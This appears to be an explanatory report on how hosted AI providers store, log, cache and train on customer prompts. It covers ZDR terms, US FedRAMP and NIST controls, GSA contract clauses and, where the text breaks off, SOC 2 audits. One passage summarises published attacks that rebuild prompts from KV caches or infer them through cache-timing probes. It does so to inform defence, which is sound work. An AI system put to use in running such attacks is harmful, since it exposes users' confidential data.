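# Assurance that hosted AI models keep sensitive data out of training and logs

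## What providers promise and where a prompt can be stored

Large AI models usually run on computers that their users do not own. A hospital, law firm or ministry sends text over the internet to a hosted model endpoint, a network address through which a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a cloud company such as Microsoft, runs the model and returns its answer. The text can include medical records, case files, source code or government documents. The customer cannot directly see what happens to the text after sending it.

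Providers respond to this worry with promises about customer content, meaning a customer's prompts, files and model outputs. They promise not to train models on it (a training exclusion), not to store it after answering, apart from listed exceptions (zero data retention, or ZDR), and not to let their staff read it. Assurance is justified confidence in claims like these, in proportion to the evidence for them. That evidence can come from government accreditation, audits, court-ordered disclosures, researchers' tests of models from outside, and some chips that can sign statements about the software they run. Its value depends first on what a provider has promised and how many places a prompt can be stored.

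### The path of one patient note

Suppose a hospital's software sends a patient's discharge note to a hosted model and asks for a summary in plain language. TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary web pages, protects the note only in transit. A gateway at the far end decrypts the request, and that gateway may not belong to the provider. For requests to its American and European addresses, OpenAI relies on Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt them inside the chosen region. The first outside computer to hold the note in readable form may therefore belong to a subcontractor.

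Gateways commonly log each request's time, account, size and network address. This is metadata, and promises about content do not cover it. OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests as "system data", which it excludes from its commitment to store data in a chosen region. It also puts the "structured output schema" in that group, the template in which a customer lists the fields that the model should fill in. A programmer can easily put patients' names into a schema as the permitted values of a field. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns hospitals against this because the company caches schemas separately from messages, for up to 24 hours after their last use, and gives them weaker protection.

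OpenAI then routes the prompt to a machine, chosen partly by its current load and partly by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the prompt's opening tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Nobody can directly recover the text from the hash, but someone who guesses the opening could check the guess against it. Customers can also attach their own key to each request to keep one group of users apart from another. A hospital that used record numbers as keys would needlessly add a patient identifier to its requests.

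Classifiers, which are automated filters and often smaller models, then score the text for signs of misuse. Their results commonly go into an abuse monitoring log, where the provider also records prompts and outputs. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API (the interface through which software calls a model) and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer when the law requires it or when reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

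Providers can keep classifier scores for longer than the text they describe. OpenAI's enterprise terms let the company run any business data through classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used", and describe the results as metadata that contains none of the data itself. ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data*, a record kept by an independent service that archives companies' terms, preserves this wording. But a score that marks a request as probable self-harm reveals something about the patient even if it repeats none of the note. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with a ZDR agreement. Under its standard terms, it keeps the text of a chat that its classifiers flag as a violation for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

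The note then reaches the inference server, where the model runs. For each token, the model computes arrays of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. Recomputing them for the same opening text wastes time and money, so providers save them in a prompt cache, also called a KV cache. A later request that begins with the same text can reuse them, and OpenAI discounts the reused part by up to 95%.

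OpenAI points out that its cache holds these tensors (the arrays) and not the tokens, but this protects a prompt less than a hospital might think. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) treats the provider as the attacker and observes that each cache entry corresponds directly to one token of the user's input, whereas a model's deeper states blend the meanings of different tokens. The paper sets out three attacks that aim to rebuild the prompt from the cache. A careful customer should regard a KV cache as a copy of the prompt in another form. OpenAI encrypts the tensors it stores, which helps if a disk is stolen. Encryption does not protect against the provider in the same way, because the provider's own machines must be able to decrypt the tensors to reuse them.

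How long the copy lasts depends on the model and the settings. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft clears the standard in-memory cache after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. When the memory of the GPU (the processor that runs the model) fills up, Microsoft's extended cache moves tensors to storage on the same machine for at most 24 hours. Anthropic says its cache stays in memory and disappears promptly after its set lifetime. OpenAI's rules vary by model generation. On older models that offer both kinds of cache, ZDR customers get the short in-memory kind by default. GPT-5.5 rejects requests for in-memory caching. From GPT-5.6 on, customers can choose only the minimum lifetime, 30 minutes or 12 hours, and OpenAI may keep entries longer, up to the 24-hour limit. Customers who want no cache on these newer models can choose explicit caching and mark nothing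 to cache. Prompts under 1,024 tokens are also not cached, so a short note with brief instructions would leave no tensors behind, while a long discharge summary would.

A shared cache can also leak information about prompts to someone with no access to the provider's machines. *CachePrune* (2026) describes the procedure common to several published attacks. The attacker, an ordinary customer, submits a guess at someone else's prompt and times the response. A fast response suggests that the server already held the matching tensors because someone had recently sent the same text. Giving each customer a separate cache is the obvious defence, though it reduces speed and uses more memory. Microsoft does not share caches between Azure subscriptions. The risk remains within a single account, which matters most for a software firm that serves many hospitals through one account. OpenAI recommends separate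 keys for separate end users to prevent such probing.

The reply returns along the same path as the note and can also leave a copy. Application state is content that a provider stores because a product feature needs it. If the hospital's software uses OpenAI's Responses API, the main interface for building applications, OpenAI stores the response for at least 30 days unless the software switches storage off. If a request runs in the background, its result stays on disk for about ten minutes so that the software can retrieve it. If the model calls an outside tool, such as a drug database run by another company, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the model sends it.

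Some copies of a prompt are not listed in any table of endpoints. Engineers debug services with traces, error reports and crash dumps, which were not designed to store medical notes but can capture the body of a failed request. Backups can hold a deleted record, so the deletion is complete only when the last backup containing it has expired. A nurse who presses a thumbs-down button under a bad summary creates another copy. Anthropic keeps the data associated with such feedback for five years. The hospital also makes its own copies, in its application logs or in a monitoring service to which it exports traces, and the model provider's promises do not cover these.

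### The terms in detail: OpenAI's API

OpenAI describes its API data controls at more length than most providers do. According to the late November 2026 version, the company has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. It did train on API data before that date. TechCrunch reported at the time that developers had long objected to the old policy, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attributed the change to customer feedback and emerging legal challenges around generative AI.

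The opt-in matters to a hospital because one person can switch it on. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that an organisation's owner can agree to share all inputs and outputs. Some customers who agree receive free daily usage, up to a million tokens on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. OpenAI asks customers not to include sensitive or confidential information in what they share. Accounts with ZDR cannot opt in, so the retention setting also prevents their data from being shared for training this way.

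Approved customers can restrict storage in two ways. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes customer content from the abuse monitoring logs but leaves the product's features unchanged, including those that store data. ZDR also removes the content from the logs, and it makes the Responses API and the older Chat Completions API treat every request as one not to be stored, even if the software is set to store it. The two options therefore differ in how they treat application state, the data that the product's features store. A hospital that mistakes Modified Abuse Monitoring for zero retention will still have its summaries on OpenAI's servers a month later.

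| What can remain | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies in abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Excluded, except some images and files | Excluded, except some images and files |
| Stored results of the Responses API | At least 30 days unless switched off | At least 30 days unless switched off | Not stored, though background requests need separate care |
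| Cached tensors | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours; shorter by default on some older models |
| Uploaded files and saved conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | Until deleted, because ZDR does not cover these endpoints |
| Images flagged as possible child abuse material | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |

OpenAI's ZDR also excludes 15 of the 28 endpoints the company lists, including file storage, saved conversations, batch jobs, fine-tuning, vector stores (searchable collections of documents) and OpenAI's hosted agents. Customers with ZDR can still use these endpoints, which continue to store content. Anthropic has the same arrangement. It tells customers not to rely on the API to block features that their ZDR agreement leaves out, and warns that "a request that succeeds isn't proof of coverage". Under Anthropic's separate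 arrangement for health data, the API returns an error for most requests that use a feature outside the agreement. That is a better design for a hospital with many programmers, any of whom might add a file upload without having read the contract.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires safeguards such as access controls, but it does not require a provider to delete a note as soon as it has answered. A hospital may miss this and assume that a compliant provider retains nothing. Anthropic offers its HIPAA arrangement as an alternative to ZDR, and may retain data under that arrangement with encryption, access controls and audit logs in place.

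No setting, including ZDR, prevents OpenAI from keeping some images. The company scans images and files on arrival for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image that a classifier flags so that a person can review it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains in a footnote that American law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind. Classifiers make mistakes, so a reviewer could see a clinical photograph that a children's ward sent to a model.

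Anthropic's exceptions are broader in one respect, since it may retain inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, even under ZDR or its HIPAA arrangement. It may also retain data under either arrangement where the law requires. Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation, so a new organisation under the same account does not get it automatically. If a customer uses the same models through Amazon Bedrock or the version Google manages, the cloud company processes the data and its terms apply. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply further retention rules to some of their most capable models to monitor for misuse.

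All of this can change during a contract. OpenAI's enterprise terms had allowed it to keep deleted or unsaved conversations past 30 days for legal reasons. ConductAtlas recorded a May 2026 revision that also allows this to protect OpenAI's services or to protect third parties from harm.

### Three promises that come apart

OpenAI's August 2026 statement promises no retention after the request, no review by personnel, and no training without an opt-in. These three promises are separate, and a provider can keep one while breaking another.

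Providers' policies on training and retention are the ones that differ most often. By default, OpenAI does not train on what businesses type into ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business, but it saves those chats until the user deletes them. Enterprise customers can set a shorter retention period, with a minimum of 90 days. A lawyer who hears that the firm's chats "are not used for training" might understandably but wrongly conclude that they are deleted, when all of them may still be on a server, where they could be stolen or subpoenaed.

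Who can read retained text depends on the customer's terms. OpenAI offers some customers an arrangement under which it keeps their content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under the ordinary API terms, according to an archived copy of OpenAI's enterprise privacy page held by ConductAtlas, authorised employees and specialised outside contractors may access stored data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. They may do so even if the data is never used for training.

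A note that is never written to disk still sits in a server's memory while the model processes it, and an engineer with enough access to the running machine could read it there. Zero retention does not prevent this, even when the provider fully honours it. Conversations can also be used for training without anyone reading them, since software can select them, strip out names and feed the rest to a model.

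Finally, deleting a chat cannot undo training on it. On consumer plans, OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the text and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Opting out of training affects only new conversations. If an older chat has already been used for training, OpenAI could delete every stored copy and fully keep its retention promise, but the model would still retain whatever it had learned from the text.

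ZDR supports the other two promises, because a provider that holds no copy of a note cannot later train on it or show it to a contractor. Customers with the most sensitive data therefore ask for ZDR even where a training exclusion already applies. Exceptions to ZDR matter more than they would in an ordinary contract, because the protection of any copy they allow depends on the other two promises.

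Consumer accounts start from weaker terms, and those terms apply even when employees use the accounts for work. A doctor who pastes a note into a personal account puts it under consumer terms, whatever the hospital negotiated. On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, data is shared for training unless the user turns sharing off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer may send the entire conversation to training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Temporary chats aren't used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Staff and contractors may read consumer content for four reasons, one of which is to improve the models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI tells people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't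 want reviewed.

### Why non-retention is hard to prove

"We did not keep it" is a negative claim, so the provider has to establish that no copy exists in any log, cache, crash dump, backup or subcontractor's system. A claim to store data in Frankfurt is easier to support, because the provider can at least show a visitor the disks. Tracing the patient note has already turned up more than a dozen places to look. An inspector can search the places on a list, but the list may be incomplete, and the provider usually wrote it. Text is also easy to copy, and copying leaves no mark on the original, so a deletion record proves only that someone deleted one copy.

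Recovering a single note disproves a provider's promise not to keep notes, but a search that finds nothing supports the promise only to the extent that it was likely to find a kept note. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital believes there is a 10% chance that its provider secretly keeps its notes. It runs a test that would detect the practice one time in five and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8% (0.10 × 0.80, divided by 0.98). If the test would detect the practice nineteen times in twenty, the same result would lower the chance to roughly 0.6%. The value of a clean audit or a decade without a reported breach likewise depends on how likely a breach was to be discovered if there had been one.

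Customers' ordinary evidence is very weak by that measure. Anthropic tells ZDR customers that they can confirm the arrangement on a console settings page that shows their account's retention period. This is a sensible check for clerical errors, since it would reveal that nobody had switched ZDR on for an organisation. But the page shows only the configuration, and customers cannot see whether every machine along the path obeys it.

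The chance of catching a breach also depends on who is responsible for it. There are four cases, and evidence that is strong for one can be worthless for another.

Carelessness is probably the most common reason that providers break these promises. The provider intends to comply, but a debugging tool records full requests, or a new feature stores files that were supposed to be temporary under the sales contract. Because nobody is hiding the fault, audits, configuration reviews and honest incident reports have a fair chance of finding it if someone looks at the right component.

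A rogue employee could break the provider's promise against its wishes. Retention terms help only partly, because they reduce how much stored text the employee could steal but do not protect a request while it is being processed. Assessing this risk requires evidence of how many people can access customer content, who approves that access, and whether a suspected employee could alter the access records. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content for its consumer services. This is the right kind of control, but its strength depends on who reads the logs.

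A court may order even an honest and competent provider to hand over data it has stored, or to start keeping data it would have deleted, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The usual terms explicitly allow retention required by law, so the provider may not have broken any promise. An audit of past practice is little help in predicting such an order. Customers' data is safer if the provider keeps none of it, or keeps it only in encrypted form with a key the customer controls, but a court might still order the provider to change how it handles future requests.

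The last case is a provider that deceives. This is probably the rarest case among large companies, which have a lot to lose, but it is the hardest to rule out. The provider controls the machines, writes the logs and chooses which documents an auditor sees, so it can show an inspector a system that deletes everything while running another that keeps the data. Evidence of the deception has to come from something the provider does not control: an employee who talks, a court that compels disclosure, a planted string of text that later appears in a model's output, or hardware that attests to the software it is running.

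## What United States government accreditation requires

The United States government also sends sensitive text to hosted models, and it can demand to see more of a provider's systems than a hospital or law firm can. It makes these demands mainly through accreditation, in which an authority formally decides, based on an assessment, that a service may handle a given class of data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that process unclassified federal information. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the program, and Congress wrote it into law at the end of 2022.

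FedRAMP is a security scheme, and its rules mostly concern keeping outsiders out, limiting staff to the access they need, and detecting intrusions. A provider can be secure in these ways and still keep prompts or train on them, so most of the government's rules on training are in its contracts.

### How a service gets accredited

Suppose the hospital with the discharge note belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Before the department can rely on a FedRAMP-approved model, the provider has to define an authorization boundary, the set of components that the accreditation covers, and describe how it protects them. An independent assessor checks the description by reading documents, interviewing engineers and testing the running system. FedRAMP reviews the resulting package and lists the service for all agencies. A department official then decides whether to accept the risk of using the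 service, and this decision is called an authorization to operate. FedRAMP used to call its own approval an authorization too. It now uses the term "certification" to avoid confusion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

The assessor inspects only the part of the note's path that lies inside the boundary. If the boundary includes the inference servers but leaves out a crash-reporting tool, the assessor can find nothing wrong while the tool collects patients' notes. FedRAMP's guidance on scope covers part of this problem with the example of an agency that connects a monitoring service to its internal applications. The service needs certification as well because it collects traces and detailed logs.

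Under the same guidance, whether a product is in scope depends on how the agency uses it. A coding assistant working on a private code repository is in scope. A public chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is out of scope if staff use only public or non-sensitive information, but FedRAMP then offers no protection if an employee breaks that rule. An address-checking service that answers "match" or "no match" and discards the address is also out of scope, partly because it does not retain the data. That is reasonable for an address, but it means that FedRAMP assumes non-retention in this case and nobody tests it.

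### 20x and the 2026 rules

Since 2025 FedRAMP has been replacing its assessment method. Under the older route, Rev5, a provider usually works with a sponsoring agency and writes a long account of how it meets controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The newer route, 20x, relies more on automated checks of the running system, and GSA expected it to shorten approvals from months to a few weeks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, providers now largely define and justify their own security methods, which FedRAMP used to prescribe.

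Automated checks could give better evidence about retention than a yearly visit. A program can check every hour that a log store deletes its contents after 30 days, but the provider chooses much of what the program checks.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 bring both routes into one rulebook. FedRAMP announced them in June in *Propelling Change* (2026) and opened 20x to all providers over the summer. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 services have until the first independent assessment they start after 1 January to meet the rules on certification itself. Providers that do not adjust will lose their certification, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*.

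The new rules also sort services into four classes, where FedRAMP previously labelled them low, moderate or high.

| Class | What FedRAMP presumes it adequate for |
|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk, such as processing public information |
| B | Most low-impact agency systems, and some others with extra safeguards |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high-impact ones with extra safeguards |
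| D | Most agency systems at any impact level |

A FedRAMP class measures how much information the provider has committed to supply, including how often and in what depth, and FedRAMP warns against reading it as a ranking of security. Some companies with excellent security choose class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. Class C would give the veterans' hospital more detailed and more frequent information about how the provider runs the service, but it would not mean that the provider deletes the note any sooner.

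The agency has to judge whether a service suits its data, but FedRAMP restricts the security requirements it can add. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), in the public preview of the 2026 rules, bars an agency from imposing further security requirements on a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need. It is arguable whether "delete prompts at once" counts as a security requirement or an ordinary term of purchase. An agency would be safer putting it in the contract.

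### What the NIST controls demand of a model endpoint

Rev5 certifications are based on SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that agencies also use for their own systems. Many of these controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as a retention period, so two services can satisfy the same control with very different practices.

The logging controls affect prompts most directly. AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event it will log and to explain why they would support a later investigation. AU-3 requires each record to establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who or what was involved. A model endpoint can meet this with an entry showing that a certain account called a certain model at 14:02 and received an answer, without recording any of the note. However, neither control forbids a provider to log the whole request, and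 AU-11 requires the provider to keep audit records for a set period. FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines set that period at a minimum of 90 days online, followed by offline storage for as long as National Archives rules require. A provider that put full prompts into its audit log would therefore have to keep them for months.

AU-3(3), an optional extension of AU-3, addresses this risk by limiting personal information in audit records to elements that the organisation has identified in a privacy risk assessment. A provider that followed it would keep patients' names and diagnoses out of the log unless it could justify including them. But NIST put AU-3(3) in its separate privacy baseline and left it out of the low, moderate and high security baselines on which FedRAMP built Rev5. The department therefore cannot infer from a FedRAMP certification that the provider follows AU-3(3), though the department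 can adopt it for its own systems.

SI-12 requires only that an organisation manage and retain information in line with applicable laws, policies and operational needs. It sets no maximum retention period, so a provider that keeps flagged prompts for two years under a written policy can satisfy it. One extension, SI-12(2), requires organisations to minimise the personal information they use in research, testing or training. NIST published this wording in 2020 and probably had staff courses in mind more than language models. SI-12(2) also belongs to the privacy baseline.

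SC-4 requires a system to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. For a hosted model, those resources include GPU memory and the prompt cache. If a server reuses memory from one customer's request for another's without clearing it, fragments of the note could leak, and SC-4 clearly covers that. SC-4 may not cover an attacker who times responses to learn whether a prompt is in a shared cache, because NIST's discussion of the control excludes covert timing channels. Whether an assessor tests for this attack may depend on how broadly they read SC-4. NIST's low baseline omits the control.

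MP-6 requires the provider to wipe or destroy storage media, such as disks, before disposing of them, releasing them or reusing them. This protects the note from whoever gets the disk next. MP-6 does not require the provider to erase any particular record while the disk remains in service.

SA-9 extends the requirements to outside services. A provider must define what it requires of a subcontractor, document who is responsible for what, and monitor compliance. For a model endpoint, the subcontractors could include the network company that decrypts requests, the company that stores error reports, and the operator of an outside tool that the model calls. The assessor therefore has a reason to ask the provider for a list of these companies.

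None of these controls mentions prompts, model weights or fine-tuning. To address this, NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems in an August 2025 concept paper. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular technology. The paper covers five situations: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. An overlay for generative AI could state that a KV cache is a shared resource under SC-4, or that audit records should exclude prompt text. It would bind a provider only if FedRAMP or an agency adopted it, or if a contract included it.

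### FedRAMP's condition on training

FedRAMP has one rule about training on customer data, which applies to AI services seeking priority in its queue. In August 2025, at the request of the government's chief information officers, it began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a provider must offer features such as single sign-on, show demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the information officers' council, and guarantee data separation (FedRAMP, 2025). Data separation here means that "any model information from training on customer data will not leave the customer environment" without the customer's authorization.

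This condition is narrower than a ban on training because it restricts only where the result of training on an agency's data can go. A provider could fine-tune a model on veterans' notes, keep it in the department's own environment and still comply. The condition does prevent the most worrying outcome, which is a model that serves the public learning from those notes. The published wording does not define "model information" or "customer environment". Fine-tuned weights surely count as model information, but it is less obvious whether a misuse classifier's threshold counts if the provider adjusted it after studying the department's prompts.

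The condition also applies only to providers that want FedRAMP to review their services first. It does not cover data storage, abuse monitoring or staff reading the data.

FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on the priority list first. In December 2025, FedRAMP (2025) expected to complete three of these AI authorizations the following month and announced that it would act as the assessor itself for the first time. Providers normally choose and pay their assessors, so this removed one conflict of interest. But FedRAMP had also promised to get these products to agencies quickly, so it too had an interest in the outcome.

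OpenAI now offers versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and its API with FedRAMP Moderate accreditation through 20x. In *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, OpenAI promises not to train on customer data, which goes further than FedRAMP's condition. Retention is the same as in the commercial Enterprise product. Conversations follow the policy the agency sets for its workspace, and OpenAI says that deletion after 30 days is not a universal requirement. If the commercial limits carry over, the shortest automatic retention period an agency can choose is 90 days.

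The government API includes endpoints for files and saved conversations, which ZDR does not cover on the commercial API. A veterans' hospital could therefore use an accredited service as intended and still leave thousands of notes on OpenAI's servers. Migration from a commercial workspace to an accredited one copies eligible conversations but not the files attached to them, so an agency that moves also has to deal with the data left in the old workspace.

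### Contract terms that do address training

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, addressed training more directly in memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025. The memorandum requires agencies' AI contracts to permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency inputs or the resulting outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. This term would prevent a vendor from training its next public model on veterans' notes. The memorandum is less clear about models that a vendor never sells, such as an in-house misuse classifier. The protection also depends on each agency writing the term into its contracts.

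GSA has since written a standard clause, 552.239-7001, for buying large language models. It issued the final text on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause prohibits contractors from using government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly authorises it. The wording appears to cover the in-house classifier too. Contractors also may not sell the data or use it for advertising, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026).

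Legally, the clause is a "class deviation", a change that GSA made to its purchasing rules without first completing formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memorandum by GSA's senior procurement executive, keeps such deviations in force until GSA rescinds them or writes them into the regulation. New solicitations must include the clause where it applies, and the contracting officer decides whether to add it to existing contracts.

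The clause takes precedence over a provider's commercial terms, which often let the provider keep data for its own purposes. But it protects only what it defines as government data. The final version excludes metadata and logs from "Data Outputs", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had counted both as government data. The law firm Alston & Bird recorded that commenters asked for the exclusion at a listening session in July.

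The clause's effect on an abuse monitoring log is uncertain. A copy of the veteran's note in the log is still text the government submitted, so it should keep its protection as an input. A classifier score attached to the note looks more like metadata, which is how OpenAI's commercial terms already describe such scores. The clause may still protect some scores under another definition, "government usage context". FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes this as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. A series of self-harm scores from one veterans' clinic might qualify. Contracting officers and providers will probably disagree about cases like this.

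When a contract ends, the clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data, including fine-tuned weights, indexes, caches and backups, and to document the deletion, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This covers many of the copies that ordinary retention terms miss. But a contract can run for years, and a duty to delete at the end does not require the provider to delete a note after answering.

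The June draft had included "eyes off" data handling, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). The final clause lets hosting, support, security and maintenance companies access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, FedScoop reports. An engineer who opens a failed request in order to repair the service could meet that standard.

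Contractors' own use of AI is a larger gap. The clause does not apply when a company uses a model only for internal work that the government is not buying, even if the model incidentally processes government data. For example, it would not apply if a consultancy hired to review veterans' records summarised them with a commercial chatbot. Other terms in the consultancy's contract may still forbid that, but the department would have to check them.

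### Defense levels and isolated clouds

The Defense Department adds its own impact levels to FedRAMP. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as medical records and export-controlled designs. Level 5 covers more sensitive controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants a cloud service a provisional authorization at one of these levels, but the part of the department that wants to use it must still approve its own use.

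As the levels rise, fewer people and systems can reach a prompt. At level 5 the provider must physically separate the service from customers outside the federal government. A level 6 service runs on infrastructure for classified data, connects to the department's Secret network and requires staff with security clearances. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg about an even more isolated GPT-4 model, which ran in a cloud cut off from the internet and was built for American intelligence agencies. The model could read files but did not learn from them.

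Isolation makes accidental training on the data much harder. A commercial training team cannot copy prompts from a Secret network without moving them across a guarded boundary, which would be a serious offence as well as a breach of contract. Isolation also disrupts ordinary abuse monitoring, because a provider's usual reviewers cannot open the logs. The provider has to run its classifiers inside the isolated cloud and either send alerts to cleared staff or leave the monitoring to the government. The logs can still exist there, and a higher impact level does not itself set a shorter retention period. The contract has to set one, and agencies buying for classified networks get less help from standard terms, because M-25-22 does not cover national security systems and GSA's clause applies to GSA's purchases.

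Rules on staff access also depend on enforcement. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, including some at levels 4 and 5. American "digital escorts" supervised the work, though many lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work after the report. ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft had given the department mentioned escorted access but did not disclose that any of the engineers were in China. The systems were accredited throughout. This is strong evidence that an assessment can miss an important fact about who has access when the provider leaves it out of the documents.

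### The duty to keep records

Agencies cannot ask for everything to be deleted, because they must keep security logs. After a series of serious intrusions, OMB issued memorandum M-21-31 in 2021, which requires agencies to keep most of these logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage. The National Archives accordingly set a 30-month retention period for cybersecurity event logs. Investigators need the logs because an intruder may go unnoticed for a year. Most of the logs need not contain prompts, but where an agency decrypts and captures its own network traffic, M-21-31 calls for keeping 72 hours of full packets, which would include the note.

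Prompts can be federal records. Under the Federal Records Act, an agency must preserve information in any form that documents its decisions and activities, and may destroy it only under a schedule the National Archives has approved. The National Archives applies the same test to prompts and outputs. A request to correct an email's grammar has little lasting value. But if an official asks a model to weigh the evidence in a veteran's disability claim and relies on the answer, the exchange may be part of the record of that decision, and deleting the only copy could be unlawful.

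These duties fall on the agency, so they do not require the provider to keep anything. The hospital can save the exchange in its own records system and have the provider delete its copy at once. The conflict arises when an agency uses the provider's chat history as its archive, which is tempting because the product already saves everything. The Compliance API in OpenAI's government version lets an agency export conversations to its own systems. GSA's clause adds two record-keeping requirements: an administrative audit trail with a summary of a model's recorded intermediate steps, and 90 days' preservation after a security incident.

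| Record | Who holds it | Does it contain the prompt? | What sets its retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency sign-in and access logs | Agency | Normally no | M-21-31: 12 months active, 18 months cold |
| Captured network traffic | Agency | Yes, if decrypted | M-21-31: 72 hours |
| Provider's security audit log | Provider | Not required | AU-11 and FedRAMP's settings |
| Saved chats and files | Provider, in the agency's workspace | Yes | The agency's workspace policy |
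| Abuse monitoring log | Provider | Often | The provider's terms and the contract |
| Official record of a decision | Agency | Where it documents the decision | Schedules approved by the National Archives |

An agency that wants both accountability and confidentiality should keep the full text itself and leave the provider with only basic access records. The abuse monitoring log is the hardest to fit into this arrangement because the provider keeps it for its own purposes and no federal record-keeping rule requires it.

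### What an authorization proves

A FedRAMP certification is good evidence that a provider is careful, and useful though weaker evidence that it guards against a rogue employee. It means that an independent assessor has examined how the company controls access, records events and repairs weaknesses, at least for systems inside the certification boundary. A hospital outside government also gets some of this assurance if it buys the same accredited version. But the government version of OpenAI's API has its own address and restrictions, so the certification does not cover the commercial endpoint.

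Accreditation is much weaker evidence if the provider is deceptive. The 2026 rules hold the provider responsible for the accuracy and completeness of everything in the certification package, even when a third party helps prepare it (FedRAMP, 2026). This makes a false statement riskier for the provider, but it also shows how much the scheme depends on the provider's own account.

GovRAMP, a non-profit organisation that runs a similar scheme for state and local governments, lists questions for buyers to ask providers in *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026). They include whether the provider trains on the customer's data, how long it retains data as context, whether the customer can request deletion, and how the customer can independently validate that protections are enforced. The last question is the hardest to answer. The documents GovRAMP suggests requesting include a model card, which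 describes a model and its limits, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Neither would show whether the provider still stores a customer's past prompts.

The veterans' hospital's contract therefore has to specify whether the provider may keep prompts for abuse monitoring and for how long, who may read them, whether classifier scores count as government data, and what evidence of deletion the provider must supply, both during the contract and when it ends. GSA's clause is a starting point for several of these terms, but it lets contractors use existing FedRAMP and audit materials to show that their subcontractors can handle government data, so a contract that uses it still relies partly on the certification it is meant to supplement.

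The clause is also hard to enforce. It allows the government to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, but these examine the model's answers and would not normally reveal a hidden log. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours of gaining actual knowledge of it. If a debugging tool has been saving veterans' notes and nobody at the company has noticed, the contractor does not yet have to report it.

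## Commercial audits and accreditation in other countries

The audit materials that GSA's clause accepts often include a SOC 2 report, and a private hospital that asks a provider for proof usually receives one too. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed SOC 2 for companies that handle other organisations' data. An accounting firm examines the provider's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures meant to ensure that it keeps its promises, and gives an opinion on them.

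### How a SOC 2 audit works

The AICPA groups its criteria into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the provider chooses which others to add. The provider also describes its system and lists the controls it believes meet the criteria. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether those controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often a year.

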